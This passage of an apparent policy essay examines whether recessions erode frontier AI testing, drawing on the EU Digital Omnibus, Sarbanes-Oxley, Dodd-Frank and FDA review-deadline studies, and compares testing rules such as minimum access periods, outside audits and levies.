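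Supporters of the delay argued that lighter rules would help European companies compete. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists a lower regulatory burden among the law's aims, and CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* describes the original proposal as part of a wider package meant to simplify digital rules and support innovation. Supporters also argued that companies couldn't yet tell how to comply. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies should have technical standards and guidelines before the duties begin, because these turn legal requirements into practical procedures.

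The two arguments justify different kinds of delay. If missing standards were the only problem, the duties should start soon after the standards are ready. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 partly followed this approach. Once the Commission decided that adequate standards or guidance existed, stand-alone systems would have had six months to comply and AI in products a year. The final law sets fixed dates instead. If the standards are ready in January 2027, makers of stand-alone systems will still have until December to comply, whereas the original proposal could have required them to comply by July.

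The competitiveness argument has no such end point, because rivals in countries with lighter rules will still be there in 2028. It also doesn't depend on a recession. The EU economy was growing when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, so the proposal is better evidence that governments will relax AI rules in ordinary times than that downturns lead them to do so. A recession would probably make the same argument more persuasive, though.

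The Omnibus also leaves the testing of frontier models largely unchanged. The duties on general-purpose models, including the safety duties behind the code of practice, kept their original dates. The EU even added new bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

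### Stricter rules after financial crises

Congress imposed new costs on listed companies in 2002 even though share prices were still falling. Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, had filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. WorldCom, one of the network owners that failed in the dot-com bust, followed in July 2002 after admitting that it had overstated its profits. Nine days later, President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the Senate had passed 99–0. The law requires managers to assess their company's financial controls and an outside auditor to check that assessment. It also bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and it created a board to inspect the auditors.

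The Dodd-Frank Act followed the 2007–09 crisis, which many voters blamed on banks. President Obama signed it in July 2010, 13 months after the recession ended. The act requires the Federal Reserve to test each year whether large banks could survive a severe recession. Congress loosened that requirement in 2018, while the economy was growing, by raising the threshold for automatic yearly tests from $50 billion in bank assets to $250 billion.

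In an ordinary recession, voters don't blame any one industry, and companies can argue that a costly rule will mean more layoffs. Politicians can see those layoffs but not the accidents the rule prevents. When people blame an industry for a crisis, they can see the harm done by weak rules and have less reason to believe the industry's warnings about strict ones. Even so, banks received relief during the financial crisis and a tougher law after the worst was over. In April 2009, under pressure from Congress, the body that sets US accounting standards eased the rules that had forced banks to write down the value of their assets.

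The new rules also tend to address whatever caused the crisis. Sarbanes-Oxley deals with accounts and audits because Enron and WorldCom had deceived investors about their finances. If an AI bust mainly hurt shareholders and lenders, Congress might regulate circular financing or data-centre debt and leave model testing unchanged. An incident like the attack on Hugging Face would be more likely to lead to longer tests. If a serious incident happened during a recession, politicians would face pressure both to tighten the rules and to relax them.

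The US midterm elections of November 2026 haven't yet changed federal law, because the new members of Congress don't take their seats until January 2027. The data centre limits that voters backed would slow construction, which could eventually delay new models, but they don't require developers to test a finished model for longer.

### What deadlines did to drug safety

Drug approval provides some of the best evidence on how time limits affect safety reviews. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced no time limits on reviewing new drugs until 1992, when Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies agreed to pay fees to fund more FDA reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.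 By 2008 the agency aimed to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or within six for priority drugs.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals clustered in the weeks before review deadlines. The odds that a manufacturer later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times. Because such withdrawals are rare, this estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 27.8.

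The FDA disputed the finding and pointed out errors in the data. Carpenter corrected them and reported that the main result still held. In the corrected data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. That 15% is about 13 drugs, and a 5% rate would have meant four or five, so reclassifying a few drugs could change the comparison considerably.

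Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the analysis over a longer period and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that reviewers had less time for the last stage of discussion and for working out how to warn doctors about risks. The paper explains that an agency might rush because everyone can see a missed deadline and Congress can punish it quickly with a budget cut, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear.

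This result is contested too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the 2012 analysis contains clear data errors and omits obvious alternative explanations. After correcting the data and accounting for more of those explanations, they found no statistically significant link between time limits and safety problems. Nardinelli had also taken part in the FDA's earlier dispute with Carpenter, so neither side is neutral.

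Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so they are more likely to reach the deadline, and they are also more likely to cause harm. A drug approved in its tenth month has had more review time than one approved in its sixth, so the comparison can't show that shorter reviews are worse. It may instead show that reviewers make worse decisions when a deadline forces them to stop.

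Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved at these times are associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially the drugs that regulators rushed most. These dates don't depend on how difficult a drug is to review, so it is harder to attribute the pattern to difficult cases running late. Regulators might still save doubtful cases for last, but together with Carpenter's work, this evidence makes it fairly likely that rushing to meet a date harms safety.

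The FDA has a deadline for its decisions, but a rule to protect AI testing would have to set the earliest date for a release. A developer's own launch date is more like the FDA's deadline, because testers have to finish by then regardless of what they have found. The drug research therefore supports letting testers postpone a launch if they need more time, but it doesn't show how many weeks they should have.

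### Rules that could protect testing in a downturn

A minimum access period would require developers to give testers a near-final model for a set time before release. In the earlier release-date example, a developer tests for 5.5 weeks in normal times and 2.8 weeks when it is short of cash. A four-week minimum would change nothing in normal times. When the developer is short of cash, it would add 1.2 weeks of testing and lower the chance of an incident from 10% to 7.4%.

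But the developer could cut its testing staff and still meet the minimum testing period. If it halved its testing capacity, and testing therefore removed risk half as fast, four weeks of tests would leave a 12% chance of an incident, which is higher than after 2.8 weeks with the full team. A minimum period therefore also needs a rule on staff, computing power or the content of the tests.

If rules required specific tests, a developer couldn't skip one, such as checking whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, just because money was tight. But if the rules only required running the test, the developer could still put little effort into getting the model to show what it can do. A mandatory outside audit would make this harder to hide, provided the auditor had enough access and didn't depend on keeping the developer happy. Sarbanes-Oxley limits the other services that auditors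 can sell their clients in order to protect this kind of independence.

A levy on developers would make evaluators less dependent on donors and government budgets, but how much it raises in a downturn depends on how the government calculates it. Suppose a testing institute needs $100 million a year and collects 0.1% of an industry's $100 billion revenue. If revenue falls by 30%, the institute loses $30 million just as developers may be cutting their own tests. If the government instead sets the institute's budget first and divides the bill among developers, the institute still gets its $100 million, though each surviving developer may pay more. The US funds its audit inspectors roughly this way, dividing the cost largely among listed companies according to their market value.

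A levy on profits would be the least reliable way to fund safety reviews in a downturn. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, caps each platform's yearly supervision fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income, so a platform that loses money pays nothing. A similar levy would raise little from AI developers while they make losses.

Companies that pay for a regulator may want something in return. The FDA agreed to review deadlines in exchange for fees from drug companies. AI developers could ask for the same deal, which would give testers more staff but also a deadline.

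### What the AI laws require

The table covers the main duties on developers of frontier models. The EU row includes the voluntary code of practice.

| | Required tests | Outside evaluators | Minimum testing period | Levy on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, including deliberate attacks on the model | Expected under the code, with exceptions | None, though the code gives 20 business days as an example | None |
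| California | Only those in the developer's own published framework | Not required, but large developers must disclose their role | None | None |
| New York, from January 2027 | Only those in the developer's own published framework | Not required, but large developers must disclose their role | None | Fees to cover the cost of a state oversight office |

The EU rules protect testing the most in a downturn, because a developer can't drop the required tests to save money. Under either American law, a developer could shorten its tests as long as it followed the framework it wrote itself. But a developer in California has to publish changes to its framework and explain the important ones, so it couldn't quietly remove a testing period it had promised.

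In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed a year later relies on disclosure instead.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, provides for outside auditors, internal controls and a board committee. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that ran short of money could drop its auditor and face only embarrassment. The accord therefore offers much the same protection as a company's own safety policy, although breaking a public promise to the president might hurt the company more politically.

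### Cost, small companies and foreign rivals

Testing rules cost developers the most when cash is short. In the cash-shortage example, the four-week minimum costs the developer about $123 million in delay and lowers its own expected losses by $106 million, for a net loss of $17 million. But if an incident would also cost other people $12 billion, the rule lowers their expected losses by $317 million. With these invented numbers, the rule is worth having unless the delay bankrupts the developer. A regulator could reduce the risk of bankruptcy by letting the developer sell to a small group of vetted customers while testing continues.

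Fixed costs are also harder for small companies to bear. Congress accepted this argument about Sarbanes-Oxley when it passed Dodd-Frank, which tightened the rules for banks but permanently exempted smaller listed companies from having an auditor check their financial controls. California similarly limits its strictest requirements to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

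In a downturn, a revenue threshold can release developers from the heavier duties when they have more reason to skimp on testing. If a developer's revenue falls from $600 million to $450 million, it escapes those duties the following year, although its models are no less dangerous. A threshold based on the computing power used to train a model avoids this, because a recession doesn't change how much computing went into the model. Governments could then subsidise testing for small companies instead of exempting them.

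The objection about foreign rivals is harder to answer, because if one country makes its developers wait, developers elsewhere can release first and win the customers. A rule that covers every model sold in a market removes much of this disadvantage there. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the EU's AI Act applies to any company that places AI on the EU market, so being based in China or the US doesn't exempt a developer. But the developer could sell in other countries first, or use the model internally to build a better one. A minimum period before release doesn't restrict internal use, and a recession would make governments more reluctant to give up that advantage unless other countries did too.
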